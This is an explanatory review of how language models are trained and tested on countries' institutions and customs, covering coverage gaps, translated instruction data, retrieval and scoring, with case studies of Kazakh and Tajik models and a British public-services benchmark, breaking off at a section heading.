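# How language models are trained and tested on a country's institutions and culture

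## Why general-purpose models get local institutions and customs wrong

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in dozens of languages. Many of these questions are about the place where the user lives, such as how to register a birth or what to bring to a funeral. Answering them well takes local knowledge, which is what residents of a place need to know about it or what others there expect them to know. It includes institutional knowledge (laws, public bodies, procedures, entitlements and deadlines) and cultural knowledge (customs, unwritten norms, history, arts, sayings and everyday life).

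General-purpose models are often weak on local institutions and customs. *Instruction Tuning on Public Government and Cultural Data for Low-Resource Language* (Laiyk, Orel and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case in which a resident asks how to get a passport and the model gives the procedure for a better-documented country. The reply can be well written and still send the person to an office that does not exist.

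Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, measured how often models default to American facts in this way. They wrote 44 questions that name no country, such as the legal drinking age or the emergency phone number, put them into 12 languages and collected the correct answers for 49 countries and regions. They tested 32 models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For questions in languages other than English, an average of 50% of responses contained the US answer. Coincidence would account for 26%, since other countries share some facts with the United States. Often the model gave the local answer and added the American one unasked, which is more a nuisance than an error. But in 6.5% of responses the American fact replaced the local one, as when a model answered a question in French about the signing of the constitution with the date of the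 US constitution.

Governments have begun to look for alternatives. In September 2026 Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, presented an Arabic-language model built by the Chinese developer MiniMax. *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) finds that motives differ by region: European governments mostly want to keep personal data at home, many in Asia and the Middle East want a local industry, and smaller economies fear that a foreign supplier could cut them off. Local knowledge is another motive. The founder of Votee AI, a Hong Kong company with a Cantonese model, told Gordon that Cantonese is the language of schools, health care and police work there, and that AI without it is close to useless.

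### How a model learns about a place

Developers train a model in stages, and a country can be left out at any of them. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict this text, much of it from the web, and picks up most of what it can later state about, say, passports. Instruction tuning then trains the model on requests paired with good answers, so that it replies to people instead of only continuing text. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers in which somebody judged one better, and pushes the model towards the preferred kind. Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often train a reward model on them to score answers in place of people.

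After training, the model's stored knowledge stays fixed. Retrieval can supplement it: when a user asks a question, software looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Researchers test what a model knows with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Many also report a separate score for each category of questions, such as history or legal aid. A low score in a category may point to a coverage gap, a subject on which training included too little usable material, but it may also have other causes.

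In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) found that material about particular societies was much more common in pretraining data than in data for later training stages. They used a language model to tag 5.6 million items, most of them from public training sets. Some cultural content appeared in 65% of the pretraining items, 12% of the instruction-tuning items, 18% of the preference items and under 1% of the items for training step-by-step reasoning. Mathematics made up almost nine tenths of the reasoning set, which explains much of the drop.

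The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because each comes from a single dataset. The pretraining sample also took 10,000 documents from each language other than English, so small languages make up a far larger share of it than of the full corpus. For the later stages, the tags cover only the users' requests, not the answers. Still, these choices alone probably don't explain a fall from about two thirds to less than a fifth.

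### Where the errors arise

**Pretraining data contains little text about the place.** A low-resource language is one with little digital text available for training, and developers' choices can shrink its share further. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, point out that about 90% of the pretraining documents for Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, were in English, compared with about 40% in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

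A small country can be poorly represented even when its language is widely spoken. In the pretraining data that Sahu and colleagues tagged, 74% of the Portuguese cultural items that mentioned a place were about Brazil and 11% were about Portugal. The United States, Spain and France came next, ahead of every Portuguese-speaking country in Africa. Mor-Lan and colleagues found a similar imbalance in models' answers to questions in Spanish, which favour Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States and neglect Honduras, Bolivia and Nicaragua. The logarithm of a country's population accounts for about 41% of the variation in how well it fares.

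The review *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) lists training coverage among the strongest predictors of performance across the multilingual literature, but notes that more data does not guarantee sound reasoning about a culture. The kind of text also seems to matter. In a small comparison of French models, *MSQA* (2026) links training on native, locally sourced text to better cultural knowledge than general fluency would predict, though the models also differed in design and training goals.

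**Instruction data translated from English.** Many teams working on other languages machine-translate an English instruction set. The translated requests still assume an English-speaking setting, and some no longer make sense. In *EuroAlpaca*, Sant, Luque and Escolano (2026) used a language model to help review 51,760 English examples and found that 21.4% needed rewriting because translation would break the task. For example, if a request says "correct the grammar in this sentence", the translation program may correct the faulty sentence while translating it. Translation can also break tasks that involve rhymes or idioms.

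They then trained four small models on the material in 50 European languages and regional varieties. Training on the directly translated data lowered the models' accuracy at following checkable instructions by 29.8% relative to the same models without the extra training, while the repaired data raised it by 12.9%. This is good evidence that careless translation does damage, but weaker evidence about passports, because the test checks things like word counts and output format, which a model can get right without knowing anything about Estonia.

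In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of Basque, English instructions tended to give better results than Basque ones, and using both did best in most settings. This may mean that instruction tuning mainly teaches a model how to respond, in which case the language of the examples matters less than whether they are sound and whether the model already learned the facts in pretraining.

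**Raters from a few countries.** Preference tuning depends on whose preferences the developers collect. In the open dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Canada accounts for 10.8% of the raters on general tasks and Brazil for 0.4%, while Kenya and Nigeria appear only among the raters for multilingual tasks. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) aimed to broaden the pool, but its 3,603 raters still came from only five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Recruitment is part of the difficulty. *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset on values, has no human evaluation from Malaysia or Zimbabwe because the crowd-work platform Prolific had too few participants there.

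It is harder to show that narrow recruitment causes wrong answers. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that tuned models leaned more towards the United States than the same models did straight after pretraining. Tuned models also listed more alternative answers per question, and the more they listed, the more often an American one was among them. But released models have usually gone through both instruction tuning and preference tuning, so the comparison cannot show which of the two is responsible. *Hidden Consensus* (2026), a paper on Malaysia, cites earlier work in which models favoured English-speaking contexts more after preference tuning. It also warns that a diverse pool of raters achieves little if the reward model learns only one averaged score.

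People rarely write down what everyone around them takes for granted, such as how many times to refuse a second helping before accepting. Models can learn such customs in pretraining only from text, and much of the text about them comes from visitors and guidebooks. The evidence for this explanation is indirect. In every dataset that Sahu and colleagues tagged, cultural facts and general references to things like food and holidays outnumbered material on social norms and preferences. Researchers who want to record unwritten customs generally have to ask people about them. *CARE* (2025) did this with native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese.

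One experiment suggests that models have more of this knowledge than their answers show. Sahu and colleagues trained a small model, Tiny Aya, on instruction data labelled by culture, place, language and subject. It scored 73.4% on a test of social norms, 8 points higher than when trained on the same data without labels, but 1 point lower on a test of everyday cultural facts. The labels added no new information about customs, so the model must already have had some of the knowledge.

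**Rules that change after training.** A model cannot learn a law from training that ended before the law was passed. The text it learns from also goes out of date. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) covers 78,361 published answers to legal questions, 36% of which cite at least one law no longer in force. Most of these were correct when they were published. For example, an answer from 1 January 2025 on paternity leave after a caesarean birth quotes the social insurance law word for word, but a new law replaced it six months later. A model trained on such pages learns the old rule from text that is confident and well sourced.

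Outdated values made up a small share of one model's wrong answers in a test of Norwegian law. Nicolaysen (2026), in *norregel*, asked models for amounts, percentages and age limits in the law at stated dates. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from 2026, got 46.7% of 880 questions right. Only 6.5% of its answers were values from an earlier version of the rule, and 46.4% were wrong in other ways, mostly numbers that appear nowhere in the provision's recorded history.

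In a second run with somewhat older models, outdated answers were 17.8 percentage points more common for rules that had changed after the model's training data ended. Those rules also had more past values, so a guess was more likely to match one by chance. When Nicolaysen counted only the most recent value that differed from the current one as outdated, the difference shrank to 3.9 points, which is within the margin of error.

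An outdated answer can also look like a foreign one. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, asked two 2026 models for the income limits of Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, in every state and the District of Columbia. GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly gave another state's current figure on 25 of the 153 questions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 10. Counting every wrong answer that matched some other state would have raised the totals to 47 and 37, but many of the extra matches were the state's own figures from earlier years or under a different reporting convention. For example, Claude's answer of 41% for parents in Oklahoma is Iowa's current limit, but it was also Oklahoma's limit in 2018. Similarly, when the resident with the passport question gets a procedure that looks foreign, it may sometimes be her own country's procedure from several years ago.

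Retrieval can help a model keep up with changing rules if the software finds the right document. *MSQA* reports that generic web search does not consistently close gaps in cultural knowledge and recommends connecting models to authoritative sources in the local language.

A model may learn a fact in English but fail to produce it in Persian. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) traces this failure to pretraining. In a controlled setting, the models that failed had very early on formed separate versions of a fact for each language. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), a model learnt facts about certain entities in English, while its further training contained no Persian text about them. Its transfer score was 39.9%, meaning that it could not produce in Persian most of what it had learnt in English.

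Conversely, a model may have learned local facts in the local language but fail to show them because its command of that language is weak. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested about 80 models in 13 languages. For each model, they measured the gap in performance between the local language and English on questions about the place, then subtracted the same gap on questions that need no local knowledge. The result is roughly the advantage of the local language on local questions after adjusting for general skill in that language.

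On the questions without local content, models did worse in the local language almost everywhere. On average, a model that would answer a question correctly half the time in English would do so about 31% of the time in the local language. After the subtraction, models did better in the local language in 98% of combinations of model and place. The method assumes that translation doesn't change a question's difficulty, and it covers only multiple-choice questions. *CulturALL* (2026) also found an advantage for the local language on natively written questions (those first written in the local language for local people). Translating them into English lowered accuracy by about 8%.

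### Speaking a language, knowing a place, sharing its opinions

A model can write good Spanish but know little about Bolivia, or know a good deal about Bolivia but still misjudge what Bolivians think of their government. Discussions of "cultural" AI often treat these abilities as one, but fixing a weakness in one doesn't necessarily improve the others.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *CultureScope* that adding multilingual data to training does not by itself bring cultural understanding. To build their benchmark, they divided culture into 140 dimensions, from geography and festivals to family structure and beliefs. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, extract about 12,000 pieces of knowledge about Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures from websites, and generated about 44,000 questions from them. PolyLM-13B, which had been trained on added multilingual data, scored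 20% on Spanish-language questions about Spanish-speaking culture, while the similarly sized Qwen2.5-14B scored 75%. In English, the scores were 46% and 87%.

This comparison is a rather weak test of the effect of multilingual data, because PolyLM (2023) and Qwen2.5 (2024) differ in much besides the number of languages. The smaller PolyLM model scored about 11%, so low that difficulty following the question format may explain the result as much as missing knowledge does. There appear to be no published CultureScope scores for 2026 models.

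Sahu and colleagues provide better support for the conclusion. They added languages to a training set one at a time and found that the number of places it covered kept growing, but the share of cultural content levelled off. Adding languages therefore brings in more countries but doesn't necessarily add much about each one.

CultureScope also found that every model answered questions about Spanish-speaking culture better in English than in Spanish, so a model's knowledge of a culture doesn't necessarily match its skill in the language. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models relevant facts along with a question, a small number of facts made the answers worse than none, and scores improved only once there were enough. Retrieving a few facts may therefore not be enough to correct a model's errors.

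Opinions are a separate matter because they have no answer key. A passport has a correct fee, but a population has a range of views on whether children should live with their parents until marriage. *PLURAL* follows social science practice in treating alignment with a culture as a match with the tendencies of a population, from which any individual may depart. Predicting the distribution of views is a kind of knowledge, but whether a model should answer as a typical resident would when asked for a view is a choice about its behavior. Someone who wants accurate help with a tax form may not want the model to do this.

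### How tests score an answer

Most benchmarks of local knowledge use multiple-choice questions because a program can mark the answers without dispute. However, guessing raises the scores. With four options, a model that knows nothing scores 25% on average. One that knows 40% of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest scores an average of 40% plus a quarter of the remaining 60%, or 55%. Scores are also noisy in small categories, and on 100 questions pure guessing will quite often score anywhere between 20% and 30%. Listing the options also makes the questions easier, since a model may recognise the right ministry in a list when it could not have named it.

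Free answers are closer to what a resident needs, but they are harder to mark. Strict marking rules can end up measuring whether a reply follows the required format. The Norwegian benchmark required a single number on a labelled last line. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored 0.5%, largely because 94% of its replies did not follow that format. Of the 53 replies that did, 7.5% were correct.

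The usual alternative is a model judge, a language model that grades or compares the answers of other models. Mor-Lan and colleagues checked 80 of their judge's decisions by hand and agreed with 92% of them. A judge's decisions depend heavily on its instructions. In CultureScope, the judge marks a free-form answer wrong only if it conflicts with the reference answer, so a vague answer could pass.

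When people do the rating, researchers report how closely they agree. Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two raters' scores rise and fall together, but it is unaffected if one rater is always a point harsher than the other. It was between 0.68 and 0.70 for the two native speakers who checked the Kazakh training data of Laiyk and colleagues. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters and corrects for chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. When three people per language checked the tags in *The Culture Funnel*, alpha for the type of cultural content ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. Alpha for the place a text was about reached 0.94 in one of the Chinese samples.

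Raters can reach this kind of agreement and still be wrong. Most of the raters for *CARE* were international students, who may agree with one another partly because they have similar lives. Low agreement can come from careless work or unclear instructions, but *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that in preference data it often reflects real differences in people's values. If half the raters in a country find a reply to an elder polite and half find it cold, the average score doesn't reflect either group's view.

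## Kazakhstan: training data from the government portal and Wikipedia

Around 20 million people speak Kazakh, and Kazakhstan handles most of its dealings with residents through a central online portal for taxes, benefits, business registration and identity documents. Until 2025, no public instruction-tuning set in Kazakh both covered local knowledge and had been fully checked by native speakers. Laiyk and colleagues built one from government pages and Wikipedia articles, trained three models on it and compared them with the untuned versions.

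### From documents to training pairs

The team collected 1,376 texts by hand from gov.kz, the government portal. It gathered another 4,400 automatically from Kazakh Wikipedia, using page metadata to select those on Kazakh culture.

A language model then turned these texts into requests and answers. The prompt was to extract all the facts from a text and write pairs in Kazakh based on them. It suggested four kinds of request ("Is it true that", "Explain", "Describe" and "List the steps") and required enough context to make each request specific. Because the facts come from a document, gaps in the model's knowledge of Kazakhstan should matter less than if it wrote from memory. The model can still misread the document or write poor Kazakh.

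To choose a generator, the team compared four models from 2024. Each wrote 100 pairs from 25 government and 25 cultural documents. Two native speakers rated the pairs from 1 to 5 for correctness (whether the pair matches the source), completeness (whether it makes sense without further context) and fluency. GPT-4o scored well above the others, with 4.38, 4.29 and 4.04. Gemini 1.5 scored 3.85, 3.64 and 3.32, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74, 3.48 and 3.09, and Llama 3.1 70B 3.54, 3.45 and 3.07. All four scored lowest on fluency.

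The raters also scored 100 Kazakh pairs from MURI, a multilingual dataset. To make these pairs, a Kazakh text is translated into English, a model writes a request that the text would answer, and the request is translated back into Kazakh. The pairs scored 3.87, 3.52 and 3.41, slightly above Gemini 1.5 on correctness and fluency, although one published sample has a page of online casino spam as its answer. Among the models that generated pairs directly in Kazakh, only GPT-4o did clearly better than this method.

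GPT-4o then generated 6,200 pairs from the government texts, about four or five per text, and one pair from each Wikipedia text. The government part, GovSet, covers 21 topics, with legal assistance, health care, real estate and education among the largest. The cultural part, CultSet, covers 17 topics, and its largest include literature, traditions and media.

CultSet reflects what an encyclopedia contains. The paper prints one sample pair for each of its 17 topics, and 11 of the pairs are about a named person, including a surgeon, a mining engineer and a prosecutor. Others explain how to cook a brisket dish or what the animal patterns on household objects represent. The dataset probably contains rather little about how to behave as a guest or what to bring to a funeral.

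### What the editors changed

Twelve native speakers with advanced degrees in languages, literature or political science, all of whom had lived in Kazakhstan for more than 25 years, compared the pairs with their source texts and corrected them. One government pair changed as follows, in English translation:

| | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Explain how to change your documents after marriage. | Explain how to change your documents after marriage in Kazakhstan. |
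| Answer | Anyone who takes a spouse's surname must replace their identity card within 30 days of receiving the marriage certificate. | First of all, anyone who takes a spouse's surname after marrying must replace their identity card within 30 days. |

The new request names the country, which GPT-4o could leave out because it had the document. Many requests lacked such details. For example, a question about a film's achievements didn't include the film's title, and a question about which document a child born abroad needs didn't mention that it was for a passport. But the edited answer on marriage no longer includes when the 30 days begin.

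Such slips are not surprising given the pace. Each editor had five full working days of work. If every pair had one editor, the editor had a little under three minutes per pair to read the source, check the pair and rewrite it.

Most pairs needed rewriting, as only 19.5% of the government pairs and 28.3% of the cultural pairs had no errors. Structural errors, meaning poorly organised text or phrasing that sounds unnatural in Kazakh, were the most common, at 33.6% of government pairs and 28.5% of cultural pairs. Grammatical errors accounted for 28.7% and 25.2%, and wrong or badly chosen words for about 18% of both sets.

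This classification has no category for factual errors, so the rates mainly measure how well GPT-4o wrote Kazakh. The editors' comments suggest that there were also problems with the content. One government question asked when applicants are responsible for the information they submit, but the answer was that the applicants themselves are responsible. The editors classified this mismatch as a grammar error. Some cultural questions asked for information that was not in the source text.

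GPT-4o also replaced Kazakh words with Russian ones, sometimes where the source text used the Kazakh term. The editors list the Russian words for "award", "career" and "museum", and a phrase for playing a role that was translated literally from Russian. At least one Russian word, the one for "loan", came from the government source text. Without the editing, models trained on the data would have learned these errors too.

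### Results on multiple-choice tests

The team fine-tuned three open models from 2024: Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) and Falcon 3 (10 billion). It trained one version of each model on the new data, one on a Kazakh translation of the general-purpose English instruction set Alpaca, and one on both.

For testing it used three sets of four-option questions by a community of Kazakh language-technology developers. They cover traditions, the constitution, and rights and society. One question asks who the dish *belkoterer* is for (people who have no teeth), and another how many hours a week employees aged 16 to 18 may work (36). The team checked a random sample of 300 questions on traditions and 200 on each of the other subjects. None of the tests draws on the documents behind the training data. The results, in percent correct, were:

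| Test | Model | Untuned | With retrieval | Translated Alpaca | New data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditions | Gemma | 49.8 | 53.3 | 51.3 | 54.3 | 56.6 |
| | Qwen | 40.3 | 41.0 | 42.1 | 44.3 | 46.5 |
| | Falcon | 45.0 | 46.0 | 45.8 | 46.4 | 47.1 |
| Constitution | Gemma | 60.0 | 65.5 | 62.7 | 64.0 | 65.0 |
| | Qwen | 52.0 | 52.3 | 60.9 | 67.0 | 68.0 |
| | Falcon | 43.0 | 38.6 | 45.0 | 49.0 | 52.0 |
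| Rights and society | Gemma | 40.5 | 45.0 | 43.0 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| | Qwen | 30.0 | 32.5 | 33.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| | Falcon | 21.5 | 22.0 | 23.4 | 25.0 | 27.5 |

Training on the new data produced higher scores than training on translated Alpaca in all nine comparisons, by 0.6 to 6.1 points. The tests are so short that a difference of a few points could easily be chance, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any single figure.

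Practice in reading Kazakh and answering questions, rather than new knowledge about Kazakhstan, probably explains a good part of Qwen's improvement on the constitution test. The model gained 16 points with both datasets and 8.9 with translated Alpaca alone, a general instruction set that is unlikely to contain much about Kazakhstan's constitution. This result fits the Basque finding that instruction tuning may mainly teach a model how to respond.

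Some of the constitution questions also need little knowledge. One sample question asks for the main idea of the section on rights. The options are the inviolability of human dignity, insulting it, infringing on it and destroying it. A model that has never seen the constitution could get this right.

Falcon's results on rights and society are close to meaningless. Its score was 21.5% before training, below the 25% expected from guessing, and only 27.5% after training on both datasets. The scoring method takes whichever of the letters A to D the model rates most likely, so a weak model's score partly depends on which letter it chooses most often. *Adapting Qwen3 to Tajik from 0.6B to 8B* (Saidzoda, Abdusalomzoda and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which the smallest Qwen3 model chose A for 95% of the questions on a Tajik reading test. After some training, its accuracy rose by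 4.2 points, but the share of its most common answer also fell to 48%, and the team did not count the rise as better understanding. Falcon's improvement may also reflect a change in how often it chooses each letter.

### Why retrieval helped so little

For each question, Laiyk and colleagues also gave the untuned models the two best-matching 256-character passages from the documents behind the training data. They found these passages with BM25, a search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight.

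Gemma gained between 3.5 and 5.5 points from this, and on the constitution test it did slightly better with retrieval than with any kind of tuning. Qwen gained at most 2.5 points. Falcon gained at most 1 point, and its score on the constitution test fell from 43.0% to 38.6%, about nine fewer correct answers per 200 questions.

Laiyk and colleagues suggest that the models' Kazakh was too weak for them to make use of the passages. The pattern fits this, since Gemma had the highest untuned scores on all three tests and gained the most. But there are other likely reasons:

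- The answer may not have been in the collection. The team deliberately chose tests that did not come from its documents, and pages about passports and pensions need not contain the text of the constitution.
- BM25 looks for matching words. Kazakh expresses much of its grammar through suffixes, so a question and a relevant passage may contain different forms of the same word.
- A passage of 256 characters is only two or three sentences, and can easily leave out the condition or number that decides the question.

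When the search fails, the model receives two irrelevant fragments before answering. CultureScope found that a few supplied facts can be worse than none, which suggests how these fragments could make Falcon get some questions wrong that it would otherwise have got right. The team included retrieval to estimate an upper bound for the untuned models, but the setup is too weak for that. It would help to know how often the search found a passage containing the answer.

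The team used BM25 because it knew of no retrieval encoder made for Kazakh. An encoder turns texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings, even if they share few words. A general multilingual encoder might have been good enough. In *Saidzoda-Kazakh-EmbeddingGemma-300M*, Saidzoda, Abdusalomzoda and colleagues (2026) tested how well several encoders matched each of 900 Kazakh questions to the right one of 488 passages. BGE-M3, a multilingual encoder from 2024, ranked the right passage first for 84.6% of the questions with no extra training in Kazakh. The smaller EmbeddingGemma did so for 60.8%, and for 78.0% after training on about 208,000 pairs, mostly in Kazakh.

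Those passages are general reading material, and results for Tajik, the Persian variety spoken in Tajikistan, suggest that legal documents are harder to retrieve. In *Saidzoda-Tajik-EmbeddingGemma-300M* (2026), the same small encoder, as released, ranked the right passage in its top ten for 69.8% of general questions but only 49.3% of questions about Tajik law. A model relying on it would therefore receive nothing useful for about half of the legal questions. Training raised the legal figure to 92.4%, and *Saidzoda-Tajik-E5-Large* (2026) reports a rise from 80.2% to 93.6% for a larger encoder. A language model wrote both the training questions and the legal test questions, so both reports describe these results as an upper limit.

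### Scoring written answers

Residents' questions don't come with answer options, so the team also had the models write answers to 500 requests held back from training. It compared the untuned models with the versions trained on both datasets, using two automatic measures and a language model as judge.

ROUGE-L measures overlap in wording. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference, even if other words come between them, and divides its length by the number of words in each text. The score combines the two fractions. If the reference is "The card must be replaced within 30 days", the wrong answer "The card must be replaced within 60 days" scores 87.5% because it shares seven of the eight words, while "You have a month to get a new one", which is roughly right, shares none and scores zero.

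BERTScore is designed to credit answers whose meaning is similar to the reference. An encoder represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers that depends on its context. Precision is the average similarity between each token in the answer and the most similar token in the reference. Recall is the average similarity between each token in the reference and the most similar token in the answer. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The score depends on the quality of the encoder, and Laiyk and colleagues warn that the Kazakh one they used may miss synonyms.

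| Model | Set | ROUGE-L, untuned | ROUGE-L, tuned | BERTScore F1, untuned | BERTScore F1, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Cultural | 15.8 | 24.9 | 30.9 | 43.6 |
| | Government | 16.1 | 25.1 | 30.4 | 42.0 |
| Falcon | Cultural | 26.0 | 28.0 | 25.2 | 26.6 |
| | Government | 26.2 | 28.7 | 22.1 | 25.4 |
| Qwen | Cultural | 27.6 | 26.6 | 43.4 | 41.8 |
| | Government | 30.3 | 28.4 | 39.5 | 37.6 |

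Gemma improved a lot and Falcon a little, while Qwen got worse on both measures in both sets. The judge, GPT-4o, received the two answers and the reference, then chose the better answer based on factual correctness and readability or declared a tie. It chose the tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen in 63% to 80% of comparisons, and its choices showed less improvement for Falcon.

Laiyk and colleagues describe the judge's results as consistent with the automatic measures, but for Qwen they point in opposite directions. The team suggests that Qwen's ROUGE-L may be lower because the model phrased correct answers differently from the reference. That is plausible for ROUGE-L but less so for BERTScore, which should be less sensitive to rephrasing. Tuning may also have made Qwen's answers more readable without making them more accurate.

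GPT-4o, the judge, also wrote the first drafts of the training pairs and reference answers. The tuned models therefore learn to answer somewhat as GPT-4o does, and it may score that style higher. Editing the drafts reduces the risk of biased scores but doesn't remove it.

Three people therefore repeated the comparison on 100 examples per model in each set. Their agreement with GPT-4o, measured as Cohen's kappa, was 0.63 on the cultural set and 0.68 on the government set. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If chance would produce 40% agreement, a kappa of 0.63 means that the two sides agreed about 78% of the time. This level of agreement is good evidence that GPT-4o was not simply rewarding its own style, but kappa does not show whether the remaining disagreements were random or mostly favoured the tuned models,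 and that distinction is what matters for Qwen.

The judge's verdicts also varied by topic. Tuning improved Qwen's results strongly on legal assistance and much less on employment. Among the cultural topics, Qwen gained most on cultural institutions and on culture and traditions, less on science and the humanities, and got worse on education and academia. Legal assistance is one of the largest government topics, so more training examples may have helped. But even if each set had supplied 500 requests, topics would have averaged fewer than 30 each, so the fall in education could be due to a handful of answers.

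### Omissions and outdated answers

The team left out culturally sensitive subjects, such as religious matters, to avoid controversy. GovSet does have a small religion category, but it covers topics such as how religious organisations register and which faiths most people follow. A model trained on this data therefore has to answer a resident's questions about a Muslim funeral or a religious holiday from what it learned in pretraining.

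Procedures also change, and Laiyk and colleagues planned to update the data every year. The constitution test is based on the 1995 constitution, which has since been replaced. Nakispekova (2026) reports in *Kazakhstan’s New Constitution Takes Effect* that the new one came into force on 1 July 2026. A single chamber of 145 deputies, the Kurultai, replaces two chambers, the Mazhilis and the Senate, and the office of vice president returns after 30 years.

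This affects the rights and society test as well. One of its sample questions is about the requirements for becoming a deputy of the Mazhilis, and the correct option is being at least 25 years old. The Mazhilis no longer exists, although the minimum age for the Kurultai is also 25. The answers to other questions may be out of date, so a model could lose marks for answering correctly under the new constitution. A 2026 score on the old questions would therefore be hard to interpret, and none appears to have been published for any of the three tests.

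The nearest recent figures are in *SozKZ*, for which Tukenov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Kazakh text. The largest, with about 600 million parameters, scored 30.3% on 7,111 four-option questions about Kazakh culture, history and traditions. Two older multilingual models scored higher, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) at 34.2% and Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion) at 37.1%. All of these models are far smaller than those behind the leading assistants, so the results are weak evidence of how well those assistants would answer a resident's questions today.

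### More text before tuning: Tajik models in 2026

The answers in the Kazakh dataset total only about 3.3 million characters, roughly the length of *War and Peace*. That is enough to teach a model a style and some facts, but not much of a language. Developers working on Tajik, which has even less digital text, have focused more on continued pretraining, which further trains an existing model to predict text in the new language.

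The amount of training text seems to affect reading comprehension. Saidzoda and colleagues first trained small add-on modules for Qwen3 models on Tajik news and books, using at most about 21 million tokens per pass. Every model became better at predicting Tajik text, but reading comprehension did not improve at any model size where the test could measure it. Continued pretraining of the 8-billion-parameter model on about 375 million tokens raised its reading score from 57.9% to 67.8%, and later instruction tuning raised it to 69.3%. The runs differed in other ways too, so the amount of text may not be the only cause.

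During 2025 the team judged its models by reading their output, and since they all wrote Tajik, they all looked like progress. But one of the smallest wrote fluently that Dushanbe, the capital of Tajikistan, was the capital of Japan.

Continued pretraining can also damage skills a model already has. *Saidzoda-Tajik-LFM-2.6B* (2026) describes a small model meant to turn Tajik requests into commands for existing systems, for example in call centres and government services. Training on raw text reduced its score on the strict version of the test to zero. Instruction tuning that included some English examples then restored its English performance and raised its Tajik score well above the starting point.

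The largest Tajik project so far is Soro, built on Google's Gemma 3 in versions with 12 and 27 billion parameters. *Soro* (Liashkov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues, 2026) describes continued pretraining on 1.9 billion tokens of Tajik, including web pages, legal documents and the textbooks for grades 5 to 11. Some of the text was educational material machine-translated from English. For instruction tuning, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 40,000 examples in the style of a teacher, based on textbooks, Wikipedia and similar sources. To recover general abilities, the team then averaged the tuned model's weights with those of Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3, in a ratio of 80 to 20.

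Native speakers checked several hundred of the 40,000 Tajik examples, and the team describes the share with defects as low, whereas most of the Kazakh pairs needed correction. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a newer model than GPT-4o, which may partly explain the difference. But the Kazakh editors also counted unnatural phrasing and small grammar mistakes, and a stricter audit of the Tajik examples might have found more defects.

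The smaller version of Soro averaged 58.2% on six Tajik tests and the larger averaged 63.8%, compared with 50.4% and 55.8% for Gemma 3. Two of the tests, on history and literature, take their questions from school textbooks for the same grades as the textbooks in the training data. That is reasonable for a school assistant, but it makes the gain weaker evidence of local knowledge beyond the curriculum. The Kazakh team avoided this kind of overlap.

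Soro has also been used in a pilot that had reached 100 schools by April 2026. Teachers reported that it saved them time preparing lessons. It sometimes made factual errors on very local subjects, such as regional geography and recent changes to institutions. Liashkov and colleagues propose adding verified local examples to the training data and connecting the model to a local knowledge base through retrieval.

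## Britain and the United States: questions about public services and voting

The Kazakh team used government web pages to train models. In Britain, researchers have used such pages as the answer key for a benchmark, and a government team has built a chatbot that answers only from them. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) present CitizenQuery-UK, 22,066 questions about British public services with reference answers. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on a third of the questions. There appear to be no published scores for models released in 2026. An early version of the work, OpenGovCorpus, appeared at a workshop in 2025.

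### Questions written from government pages

The team started with 2,781 pages from GOV.UK, the British government's official website, which covers topics such as benefits, immigration and driving licences. It gave each page to Qwen 2.5 72B, a 2024 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and instructed the model to invent a resident, write a question this person might ask and answer it using only the page's text. Each page yielded nine question-and-answer pairs, and the team then removed generation errors such as missing values.

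Language models tend to write stiff questions full of keywords. To get closer to how people write, the team drew on posts from online forums, mainly Reddit, and put examples in Qwen's instructions. In one example, someone who has not paid council tax for a long time asks how to find out what they owe and set up a repayment plan.

Each invented resident has an age group, an education level, an occupation, an income level, a level of digital skill and a home in England, Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. The tested model receives these details along with the question. These details can change the right answer, since some benefits available in England do not exist in Scotland.

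The question sometimes doesn't suit the person asking it. In one published sample, a girl under 18 asks how to get help from the tax authority because she can't afford a refund that she owes an employee. The reference answer is also muddled. It gives a typical processing time of three weeks, "but" up to 10 days for people who provide their bank details, which wrongly implies that 10 days is longer.

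Three people checked the data by reading the same 100 pairs twice, and the team adjusted the instructions in response. The paper doesn't report how many pairs had errors. Qwen's English probably needed less correction than GPT-4o's Kazakh, but good English doesn't prevent content errors like the one about the refund.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

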